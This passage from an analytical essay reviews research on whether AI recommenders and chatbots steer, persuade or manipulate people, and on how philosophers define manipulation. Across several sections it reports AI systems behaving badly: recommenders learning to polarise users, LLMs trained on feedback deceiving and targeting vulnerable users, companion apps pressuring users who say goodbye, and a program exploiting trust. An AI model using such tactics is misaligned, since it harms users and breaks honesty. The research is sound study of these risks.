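Designers might hope to prevent planned influence by training agents only on immediate rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how well this works in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present when a behaviour would improve the agent's score, and hidden when the agent wouldn't learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. In their test, an agent plays each round of a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round, so an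 agent trained only on the present reward should never cooperate.

With ordinary training, agents behaved as expected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Agents trained this way often learned to cooperate. Each copy still learned only from immediate rewards, but copies that happened to cooperate did better over time, so selection kept them. Even without population-based training, a simple Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. Its present and previous moves were usually the same, so it credited the present move with a reward that came from the previous one.

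A company might do something similar without noticing. If it runs several recommenders for three months and keeps the one that earned the most, it may select the one that changed its users most profitably, even though no engineer asked for that and none of the recommenders plans ahead.

### What the simulations assume about users

The game has no users. Researchers have built simulated users to study how recommenders might change people, and their results depend heavily on the rules for how those simulated users change.

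Krueger and his co-authors also built a toy news site. Whenever the site puts an article at the top, interest in its topic rises among users of the type that saw it. Users also become more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interests them. Because these rules guarantee that users change, the experiment tested only whether population-based training makes the change larger. With this training, the recommenders became accurate sooner and users' interests changed faster and further, although the extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. As a remedy, the researchers rotated the agents among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

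The toy site can improve its predictions by changing what its users like, or by losing the users it predicts badly. In a typical run, nearly all the users who remained after a few hundred steps were of a single type. Departures can make an audience more extreme even if no one changes their mind, so a more extreme audience on a real platform doesn't by itself show that the platform made anyone more extreme.

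Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated an agent that makes 30 political news recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. Whenever she sees a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing articles rises on average, to a maximum of 75 per cent. Likewise, seeing left-wing articles makes right-wing users more likely to click on right-wing ones.

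Under this rule, tampering could get the agent more clicks. If it recommends only left-wing articles and her chance of clicking stays at 40 per cent, she clicks on 12 of the 30 on average. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise that chance to its maximum of 75 per cent, the agent could expect 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75, or about 17 clicks. The Q-learning agent learned such a strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the opposing side, and the second half showing articles from the user's own side. It did the same with politically committed users it hadn't met in training. It followed the initial tastes of the centrist, whom the rule gives it no way to polarise.

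This shows that a standard learning method can find a way to increase its reward by polarising people if its environment contains one, but not that real environments do. Kasirzadeh and Evans base their rule on research into social media users, but call their version greatly simplified. The rule also conflicts with the usual account of filter bubbles, in which people become more extreme by seeing too much of their own side. If that account were right, the system would increase its reward by showing people more of their own side. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule, a designer who added opposing views to a feed as negative feedback would be polarising its readers.

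The researchers compared their agent with a crude policy that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever source has done best. The crude policy earned about as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept leading to the tampering strategy even though a safer one was almost as good. But the result also suggests that a company in this position wouldn't lose much by ruling out tampering. The comparison is imperfect because the crude policy also shows some opposing articles during its random phase, and some of its clicks may result from them.

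*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a different rule, in which simulated users drift towards "convenient" preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. The rule comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to like. The researchers also made users more predictable in two regions of the preference space, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving users there.

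They compared a myopic recommender, which optimises only immediate engagement, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. The long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic one had a similar but weaker effect. A third recommender also had a long horizon, but its training objective penalised unwanted shifts. The table shows how the items users chose scored under three sets of preferences: those they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

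| Recommender | Preferences at the time (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender gets the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that were worth nothing to them by the standards they started with. The third recommender's high scores in the last two columns are less impressive than they look, because it was trained to maximise exactly those scores. Its loss of engagement is more informative. Carroll and his co-authors call that loss slight, but 5.28 is about 30 per cent below 7.49, and a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

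The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that real users may change in more complicated ways. Their use of random recommendations to represent users' "natural" development is also debatable, since random selections from a catalogue full of conspiracy videos would still influence them. Their practical proposal, which doesn't depend on that choice, is for companies to train a model on past interactions and use it to predict, before release, how a new recommender would change its users.

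Keeping agents short-sighted, as these simulations might suggest, isn't a general solution. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show why in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy content and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure at +100. An agent that maximises the rating Bob gives at each exposure will convert him if it plans over three or more rounds, so here a short horizon protects him. In another example, clickbait raises engagement at once but makes users lose faith in the recommendations. An agent that looks one round ahead always chooses clickbait, while an agent with a longer horizon avoids it because it accounts for the later losses. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

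### What a click reveals

All these agents learn from responses such as clicks, but a click shows only that something worked, not why. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender has the same record for both students and will treat them the same way, but an article about federal politics will probably interest only Alice.

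A user may also click in a moment of weakness. Burr and colleagues cite figures from Time Well Spent, a campaign against addictive technology, and Moment, an app that tracks phone use. Facebook's users spent an average of 59 minutes a day on it, and 64 per cent of them regretted their use. In general, the apps people regretted using most seemed to be the ones they used most. An agent that measured approval by time spent would rate these users as highly satisfied.

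Those figures need some caution. People who install an app to track their phone use are more likely than others to be unhappy about it, and Burr and his co-authors don't say how respondents were chosen or how the question was worded. A person may also regret the last twenty minutes of an hour on Facebook without regretting the first forty, and her regret doesn't prove that she was unable to stop.

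The 2012 news study, in which a model of the BBC audience's clicks ranked three tabloids above the BBC, is weaker evidence of weakness of will. The model did better than chance at predicting which of two stories would get more clicks, but it could still have made many mistakes. It learned from choices among stories already on a news site's front page. People also choose a newspaper for reasons that a model of headlines can't detect, such as trust. Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini could measure only average taste, because they lacked access to individual users' records.

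Neither source directly measures what people can't resist. To do that, researchers would need to find people who had decided not to click and see whether they clicked anyway. The regret figures support the idea of irresistible content better than the news study does. But whatever the two findings show, an agent that learns from clicks has trouble interpreting lasting changes. Suppose one user has been persuaded and now enjoys Y more than X, while another is stuck in the habit of watching Y but enjoys it no more than before. If both choose Y every time, the formula assigns both a higher utility for Y.

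### Is there a true preference to find?

One response, proposed by Stuart Russell's research group, is to design systems that treat their stated goal as imperfect evidence of what people want and act cautiously in unfamiliar situations. Burr and colleagues think the proposal is worth exploring but doubt that uncertainty about the goal is enough. Such uncertainty helps if there is one set of preferences that the agent hasn't yet identified, because further observation should then bring its estimate closer to the truth.

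But people may not have just one set of preferences. Psychologists often distinguish a fast system that relies on habit and emotion from a slower one that deliberates. Suppose the baker chooses Y nine times out of ten at eleven at night, and X nine times out of ten on Saturday mornings. An agent that pools equal numbers of both will infer that she is indifferent between them, which isn't true of her at either time. If the agent includes the time of day in its model, it will predict her choices very well. But more data on her clicks won't settle whether it should serve her night-time preferences or her morning ones, because that depends on which judgement should count.

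Asking her doesn't entirely solve the problem, because she will probably answer the survey in a reflective mood, which favours the deliberating system. That may be the right choice, but the designer has made it for her. Her reflective answers also may not always show what she really wants, since people sometimes tell surveys what they think they ought to enjoy.

Some behavioural economists go further and argue that people often have no settled preference until they have to choose, and then form one based partly on how someone presents the options. If the baker has no prior opinion about X and Y, the order of the list may help to create the preference that her click seems to reveal. The agent writes the list and then treats her click as information about her, so it has influenced what it is trying to measure. She probably does not form all her preferences this way. She may be undecided about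 two videos but sure that she wants to learn to bake.

Even an agent that always knew exactly what she wanted would face a difficulty, because her wants change. Twenty visits are worth 100 to her by her original values if she always gets X. If the site shows her seven trailers and then Y, the visits are worth only 47, because she leaves seven times, getting 3 each time, and gets 2 from each of the other thirteen visits. By her later values, the trailers and Y are worth 92.5, which is still less than 100. Over 40 visits, however, they are worth 202.5 by her later values, compared with 200 for X. An agent designed to maximise her own satisfaction would therefore also show her the trailers if it counted more than 35 visits, even if no company profited.

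Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of cases in which users can switch from one set of preferences to another but cannot switch back. They prove that if users would be more satisfied on average after the switch than they could ever be without it, an agent that maximises their satisfaction as they experience it will cause the switch, given a long enough horizon.

They examine eight possible goals for such an agent and find a flaw in each. An agent that serves the user's initial preferences can keep her from changing them. A therapy chatbot that learned its goal from a patient who endorsed his own unhealthy patterns of thought would keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Such an agent can also make the user miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an agent that serves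 this ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he hates the life once he has it.

If the agent serves the user's final preferences instead, it can do anything to her as long as she approves afterwards. Carroll and his co-authors think this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. Unless developers take precautions, an answer that wins raters over by flattering them or hiding information may score as well as a good answer.

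The same numbers could describe both Bob, whom the agent turned into a conspiracy theorist, and a child who hates practising scales but grows up to love music under a teacher's influence. Most people would be glad that the teacher had influenced her, so the fact that the agent produced Bob's new preferences isn't enough reason to discount them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case doesn't always determine which influence is legitimate, so someone has to judge the kind of change involved.

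One of their proposals avoids that judgement by requiring unanimity. The agent may act only if the result is at least as good as having no agent by every set of preferences the user could come to have. This works well in the trailer example. Without the site, the user gets 3 per visit, or 60 over 20 visits, so the rule forbids the trailers and Y, which give her only 47 by her original values. It allows the site to offer X, which is worth 100 by any of her values. In Bob's case, though, the only policy that passes is to do nothing, and the same would be true for the music teacher whose pupil has the same numbers.

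## How much control over people has been demonstrated?

Simulated users change only in ways their programmers allow, so evidence of control has to come from experiments on people. Researchers have run good experiments in laboratories and in chatbot conversations, but the tasks differ greatly, and an effect that looks large as a percentage can amount to two extra mistakes in a keyboard exercise.

### What a demonstration would need

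To demonstrate control, researchers would have to choose the target behaviour in advance. Almost any program changes its users somehow, so someone choosing the target afterwards could pick a change the program happened to cause. Researchers would also need a comparison group that wasn't steered, because a baker steered towards a tutorial might have been about to watch it anyway.

Studies would have to report on individuals as well as averages to demonstrate control. If a program raises the share of people who choose a video from 50 to 70 per cent, it may have made everyone somewhat more likely to choose it, or it may have completely persuaded a fifth of the audience and had no effect on the rest. The effect should also persist under some opposition, such as when people know they are being steered, want something else, or have had a few months to reconsider.

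A comparison group is enough to show that a program influences people. If the researchers also chose the result beforehand and the program produced it, the experiment shows steering. Control also requires reliability, meaning that the program succeeds with most of the people it is aimed at and keeps succeeding when they resist.

Control is a matter of degree, so it makes sense to ask for success against resistance, even though a con artist can control a victim who suspects nothing. A program that stops working once people hear about it controls them less than one that still works on people who have read an exposé of it.

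### Two squares and fifty rewards

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs to steer people's behavior in three simple tasks. In one task, a player chooses between two squares on a screen 100 times. Before each choice, the program sets whether each square will pay. After the choice, a smiley or sad face shows the player whether she has won a cent. The program was trained to get her to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. But it has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it can't assign more rewards to the target.

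Training such a program directly on people would take far too many rounds, so the researchers fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played without any steering, and let the program practise against this imitation player. They then tested the program on 157 new people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These players chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent one might expect with equal rewards on both sides.

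The program's main strategy was to place the other square's rewards on rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it. In a typical simulated session, it rewarded the target several times in a row until the player settled on it, and then used up the other square's rewards. It also began to reward the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later while the player kept choosing the target. If the player switched to the other square, the program briefly rewarded the target more often. With players who tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go back to the target, it put a reward on the other square immediately after each failed attempt.

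The player never receives a false statement about either square. The program makes her experience unrepresentative, and she reasons from it, much as the baker judges home-milled flour by the videos in her feed.

How well this works depends on the quality of the program's model of the player. The researchers also trained a program against Q-learning, the standard learning method from the earlier simulations. It got Q-learners to choose the target 73 per cent of the time, but the network that imitated people only 58 per cent of the time. The program trained on human data got Q-learners to choose the target only 55 per cent of the time. It could, however, steer a new player using only data from 484 other people and that player's choices during the session.

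Real people were also somewhat harder to steer than the imitation player, which chose the target 76 per cent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the training data may have differed from those in the test. Whatever the reason, results from simulated users may overstate how well an agent can steer real people, even when the simulation is fitted to hundreds of them, as this one was.

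### Extra mistakes and misplaced trust

Another task tests attention. The player presses the space bar whenever she sees a common shape and holds back when she sees a rare one, which appears in 10 per cent of the 350 rounds. The program decides when the rare shapes appear and is trained to cause as many mistakes as possible. It learned to put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people's attention had slipped. Players made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the shapes appeared in random order.

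That is a 23 per cent increase, but only about two more mistakes in 350 rounds. The experiment shows steering, because it has a clear target and a proper comparison group. But the program received no information about how the player was responding, so the experiment doesn't show control in the sense used earlier, and the case is closer to Dennett's thrown ball than to his drone.

A trust game gave the program more freedom. In each of ten rounds, the human player receives 20 units of money and can give any part of it to the program. The experimenter triples whatever the player gives, and the program decides how much to return. If the player gives 10, the program receives 30. If it then returns a third of that, both finish the round with 20.

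The researchers trained one program to earn as much as possible and another to make the two sides' total earnings equal. The first program began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once the player trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than either the second program or random repayments. The second program also began with generous repayments, to encourage larger investments, then adjusted them to even out the totals. It left a smaller gap between the two sides than random repayments did.

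This comes closer to Dennett's stricter condition for control, since one training method worked for two opposed goals. But the game has few states to choose from, and each program reached its goal only on average. The players also had little reason to be careful, because a unit was worth one cent.

### A competition to bias people's choices

The task with two squares came from a competition. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited academics to find out whether quantitative models of choice could be used to influence people more efficiently than psychological rules of thumb. Entrants designed ways of allocating the rewards, and the organisers tested the designs on 3,521 people. Comparing people who did the same task under rival designs shows how much difference the design makes, so it is better than comparing their choices with an assumed baseline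 of 50 per cent.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry based on the hunch that people like regularity. At first, every second choice of the target square is rewarded. Later it is every third, then every fourth and every fifth, so the player keeps discovering a new pattern. If she tries the other square, the pattern stops and resumes only when she commits to the target again. The other square's rewards appear mostly while she is absorbed in the pattern, and any that remain come at the end.

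The 262 people who played against this algorithm chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate Dezfouli and colleagues achieved with neural networks. The two methods were never tested on the same players, but a few hand-written rules based on a good guess about what attracts people can apparently work as well as a trained program in a task this simple.

The published accounts of the competition seem to disagree about who won. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their algorithm beat every other entry, but the organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that the approach based on quantitative models was the most successful. According to a university announcement published by Technion UK (2025), the best design used a model of human choice called CATIE. Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with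 Math* reported that this design also beat the entries built on Q-learning. This fits Q-learning's poor results as a stand-in for people in the earlier experiment.

The likely explanation is that the competition had two tracks, one for schedules fixed in advance and one for algorithms that responded to each player's choices. The algorithm based on regularity was of the second kind, and it beat the strongest fixed schedule by between 3 and 8 percentage points. That puts the fixed schedule at roughly 65 per cent, so about three quarters of the shift away from an even split came from a good general model of people, and the rest came from responding to the individual player.

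### How many of the players did it steer?

Players chose the target 70 per cent of the time on average, but individual rates had a standard deviation of about 17 points, judging by the figures that Shani-Narkiss and his co-authors report. If the rates roughly followed a bell curve, about one player in eight chose the target no more than half the time, and about one in eight chose it at least 90 per cent of the time. The algorithm therefore steered most players to some extent, came close to controlling a few, and had no visible effect on others.

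Steering reduced the players' winnings slightly, to about 25 cents on average, compared with around 29 for players under the other designs. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would also expect to win 25 cents, since on average she would find half of the 50 rewards wherever the algorithm put them, but she would choose the target only half the time.

So a player who knew about the steering could have escaped it completely by tossing a coin for each choice, without earning any less. The organisers kept players unaware of the steering, so the results can't show how many would have done this. Escaping from a feed is harder, because anyone who picks videos by coin toss will probably be bored.

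These effects are much larger than those of most nudges outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and his co-authors report a standardised effect size of 1.16 for their algorithm, which is the difference divided by the spread among individuals. They contrast this with the average effect of 0.04 that Maier and colleagues found in a meta-analysis of nudging studies, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Some nudges are much stronger. In one study of organ donation, making consent the default raised people's willingness to donate by 16 to 57 per cent.

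People in the laboratory are easy to steer partly because they have no reason to prefer either square, no other source of information and nothing else to do. People reading a news site have opinions, friends and other things to do. The laboratory results show that steering is possible under favourable conditions, but they may overstate how much the same methods could influence news readers.

### Adverts and rankings

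Burr and colleagues cite an advertising experiment by Matz and colleagues (2017) as evidence of control. The experiment reached 3.5 million people, and adverts fitted to their personalities led to up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases. The target is clear enough, since advertisers decide in advance that they want a click or a sale.

These numbers are relative increases, and "up to" means that they describe the most successful comparison. As in the earlier example of 10 and 14 clicks in 1,000, the adverts may have had no effect on nearly everyone who saw them.

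Experiments on advertising platforms may also compare different audiences, because the platform's software, rather than the experimenter, may decide who sees each advert. If it sends each version to the people most likely to click on it, some of the difference in clicks comes from the audience. Only random assignment rules this out, however large the sample. Without it, the 40 per cent could partly measure how well the platform finds interested people, which is different from changing their minds.

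Some of the most direct public figures on video feeds come from YouTube. Views fell by 20 per cent after the company began to use watch time in its ranking, which suggests that a change in ranking can greatly affect what millions of people click on. But the fall was a side effect of the change, and comparing totals from before and after can't show who changed their behaviour or what they would have done otherwise.

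YouTube could get better evidence from an A/B test, which can meet the standard for steering if it assigns users at random and engineers choose the target in advance. To learn whether a feed controls anyone, the company would also have to measure how effects vary among users and whether they last, which a single site-wide average can't show. The figures on regretted phone use are even weaker evidence of control because they have no target and no comparison group.

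### Fourteen minutes with a chatbot

Unlike an advert, a chatbot can reply to a person's objections and keep supplying arguments for as long as she stays. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive such conversations can be. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations, and registered their main plans before collecting the data.

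In three of the experiments, each participant rated her agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a person or a chatbot, and then rated it again. The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade by giving information. A control group chatted with a chatbot about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

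| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the neutral chat | The chatbots' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight hours on paid research. During the coaching, they practised against the chatbot that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap, but the debaters' own improvement of about one point could have been due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual who outperformed the average chatbot by more than luck would explain.

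The chatbots lost their lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited them to messages of human length at human speed. Without those limits, they replied in less than a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. An unrestricted chatbot wrote about 1,900 words in an average conversation, nearly seven times as many as a coached debater. It made around 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 for the restricted version.

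Hackenburg and his co-authors think the number of claims explains most of the chatbots' advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, making more claims per conversation correlated very strongly with larger effects. But 13 groups is a small sample, and the groups that made more claims also differed in other ways. Restricting the chatbots' speed and length provided firmer evidence because it changed the chatbots directly, but both changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

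Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that it had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from the false claims as from the true ones.

### From agreeing to giving money

A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, so it doesn't show what percentage of people changed their minds. Individual changes are clearer among people who began by opposing the stance. After talking to a chatbot, 48 per cent of them ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader.

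A success rate of 48 per cent among opponents is high for one short conversation. A small majority were still not converted, so a campaign using such a chatbot could count on persuading many people in a large group, but not any particular voter. The same was true of advertising, but the chatbot's effect on individuals is large enough that "influence" is too weak a word for it.

The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to a chatbot or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the chatbot by 21.3 pence.

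The chatbot increased both the number of donors and the amount each donor gave. But the stakes were low, because participants were giving away a bonus they had only just received. It would be harder to persuade them to set up a monthly direct debit. Hackenburg and his co-authors also cite earlier findings that changes in attitude don't always go with changes in behaviour, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act politically. So when the chatbot was seeking donations, they told it to explain what a gift would achieve.

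Other trials suggest that whoever instructs a chatbot largely decides which way it persuades people. Hackenburg and his co-authors cite two papers by Costello and colleagues, one in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy beliefs and another in which they talked people into them. They also cite work by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro on chatbots that persuade people to buy things, which is closer to what an advertising system would be used for.

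### Awareness, resistance and time

The researchers in these experiments didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, or ask them which they thought it was. This matters for the condition about awareness. Hackenburg and his co-authors report that, in earlier research, labelling a message as AI-generated didn't reduce its effect on people. But someone who sees only the word "AI" knows much less than someone who learns that a program has instructions to change her view and that many of its claims may be false.

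The people who began as opponents offered some resistance, and the chatbots' lead over human persuaders was larger among people who agreed less at the start. This may be partly because those who already agreed had less room to increase their agreement. Opposing a policy is also different from trying not to be persuaded. The participants had volunteered for a paid conversation and could end it after two exchanges. People who would never agree to such a conversation might react differently, or might close the window.

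In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments gave new ratings 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. Participants in the fundraising experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the chatbot nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

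So about a seventh of a single conversation's effect on people's opinions remained many months later. This decay limits how far one message could change a population's views. But the remaining effect was measurable and came from 14 minutes of text, and some people talk to chatbots every day. Hackenburg and his co-authors leave to future research whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, or whether they would level off as in the feedback loops described earlier.

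The timing of persuasion can matter as much as how long it lasts. A campaign that reaches voters the day before an election only needs to change their minds until they vote, and a shop may only need a customer to want something until she pays.

### When the chatbot's reward depends on the user

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments followed instructions and were not rewarded when a participant changed her mind. The experiments showed how persuasive such software can be, but the chatbots lacked the incentive that makes a recommender or advertising system an intelligent software agent under the definition. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) gave language models this incentive by training them to earn positive feedback from users, such as a thumbs-up.

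The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what training can do to a chatbot but does not show how people would respond.

An average across all users can hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose a chatbot makes vulnerable users, who are 2 per cent of its users, 50 percentage points more likely to keep paying for a service they don't need. If it has no effect on anyone else, the average rises by just one point. A company that looked only at the average could conclude that its chatbot had almost no effect, although it had come close to controlling the vulnerable users.

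*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested human participants because simulated users leave out things that affect how easily a person can be influenced. A real person's beliefs and emotions change during a conversation, and she has consequences to worry about, such as losing money or falling out with a friend. The participants made financial or emotional decisions. People usually have preferences of their own in such matters, so these decisions are a more realistic test than a choice between two identical squares.

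A companion app that profits from longer conversations has a reason to keep users from leaving, so its replies to their goodbyes are a good place to look for manipulation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) analyses 1,200 replies to farewell messages, 200 from each of six platforms, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. Each conversation had four exchanges before the farewell. Two coders sorted the manipulative tactics they found into six types. In some replies, the companion implied that leaving would hurt it or pressed the user with questions. In others, it carried on as though the user had not said goodbye.

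These conversations are good evidence of how the apps reply, because real companion apps wrote the replies. But a language model played the user, so they can't show whether people stay longer as a result. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign real users who say goodbye to get either a reply urging them to stay or a plain one, then record what they do next. They would also want to know how those users felt about the app a week later, because urging people to stay might prolong a conversation by a few minutes but lead them to quit the app.

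### Influence, steering and manipulation

| Evidence | Result | What it establishes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Two squares | About 70% chose the target, against an expected 50% | Steering of most players, while they were unaware of it |
| Attention task | 11.7 mistakes instead of 9.5 | Slight steering, without feedback |
| Adverts fitted to personality | Up to 40% more clicks | Steering of a crowd, if the audiences were comparable |
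| YouTube's ranking change | 20% fewer views | Influence on a crowd |
| Chatbots on policy | About 13 points, falling to 2 within months | Strong steering for a short time |
| Chatbots trained on feedback | Targeting of the vulnerable 2% | Nothing directly, because the users were simulated |

None of these results shows full control of individuals, which would have to work reliably even on people who know about it and resist. The trust game and the task with two squares come nearest in design, since they have a goal-seeking program, feedback and human players, but they involve only a few cents and a choice that nobody cares about. The persuasion experiments involve opinions that people do care about, but the chatbots had no goal of their own. A program that combined the persuasiveness of those chatbots with the incentives that Williams and Carroll studied, both of which companies already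 have, would be a more serious candidate for a controller than anything in the table.

How far a program can steer someone also doesn't determine whether it manipulates her. The fair program in the trust game steered its players towards an equal split that many of them would have welcomed. A chatbot that changes a person's mind with 37 relevant and true facts has a large effect on her, but most people would call that informing her.

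Other cases look worse even though their effects are smaller or unknown. The selfish program in the trust game built up trust in order to exploit it, and the algorithms in the task with squares hid half the evidence from people who were trying to learn from it. A chatbot told to persuade may also make false claims that are as persuasive as true ones, and its listener will rarely notice. Researchers judged some of the companion apps' farewell replies manipulative from the wording alone, without knowing whether any user had stayed.

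## What distinguishes manipulation from other kinds of influence?

An attempt to steer someone can be manipulative even if it fails, so researchers could judge the companion apps' farewells by their wording alone. Suppose a furniture salesman tells a customer that only a man of rare taste would choose this sofa, and the customer laughs and walks out. The salesman's flattery was manipulative even though it didn't steer the customer. Steering also needn't be manipulative, as when a site finds the baker the tutorial she wanted.

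A manipulative action is what the influencer does or aims at, whether or not it succeeds. A manipulated action is what the influenced person does because the manipulation succeeded. The salesman's flattery was a manipulative action, but it did not lead to a manipulated action.

Philosophers who define manipulation don't all define the same thing. Robert Noggle defined manipulative action in 1996 as a kind of attempt. Anne Barnhill, in the workshop draft *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, treats manipulation as a success term, meaning that you have manipulated someone only if the other person falls for it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Introduction and overview of chapters*, report Klenk's view that being manipulated needs a different analysis from manipulating.

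An auditor can find manipulative actions in an app just by reading its scripts. But to show that the scripts caused a user to keep her subscription, the auditor also needs evidence of what she would have done without them.

Philosophers usually test a definition of manipulation against cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey Noggle last revised in March 2026, begins with a case in which Irving wants Tonya to do X, but she plans to do Y. He has run out of good reasons to give her and won't use force. He can still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement, or let her know he will sulk if she does Y. People commonly call all of these manipulation. A good definition would cover them while excluding honest argument and threats at gunpoint.

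### Hidden influence

A popular answer in writing about the internet is that manipulation is hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend this view in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, where they define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her. Her vulnerabilities include biases that nearly everyone has and her own fears or money troubles.

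Their best example is a doctor's advertisement. A banner with the doctor's contact details on a health website informs people who are looking for a doctor. Even with the same wording, the banner becomes manipulative if the doctor is a psychiatrist and the system shows it only to people it identifies as possibly depressed, at the hours when it predicts they will feel worst.

This account also explains why people resent manipulation differently from coercion. Someone who hands over her wallet at knifepoint is angry about the threat, but she knows why she complied. If a user learns months later why the psychiatrist's advertisement kept appearing at midnight, she feels that the advertiser used her, because she didn't understand her own decision when she made it.

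Much manipulation is done openly. In one of Barnhill's cases, Janice has booked a trip to Brazil, and her father, Mike, thinks she should save the money. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. The manipulation can work even if Janice knows exactly what her father is doing.

Susser and his co-authors reply that open guilt-tripping is usually an attempt at hidden influence that the manipulator has failed to hide. Once Janice sees what Mike is up to, she can take it into account like any other factor in her decision. They would call Mike manipulative if he often behaves this way, but would say he has succeeded in manipulating Janice only if she didn't notice.

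This reply works for some cases. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that people complain about obviously manipulative advertising, such as ads for camping gear that appear after they have watched one documentary about the outdoors. If manipulation had to be hidden, they suggest, such complaints would be confused. Susser and his co-authors can answer that people are complaining about a manipulative action that the advertiser bungled.

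The view that manipulation must be hidden works less well for Janice, who sees through her father and still cancels, or for a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Some philosophers say that only the manipulator's intentions need to be hidden. That fits Iago, who pretends to be Othello's friend while planning to ruin him, but not the teenager, whose intentions are clear to everybody in the house. Another defence reclassifies open cases as coercion. That seems a stretch for Janice, since her father has neither threatened her nor taken away any of her options.

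### Getting past a person's reason

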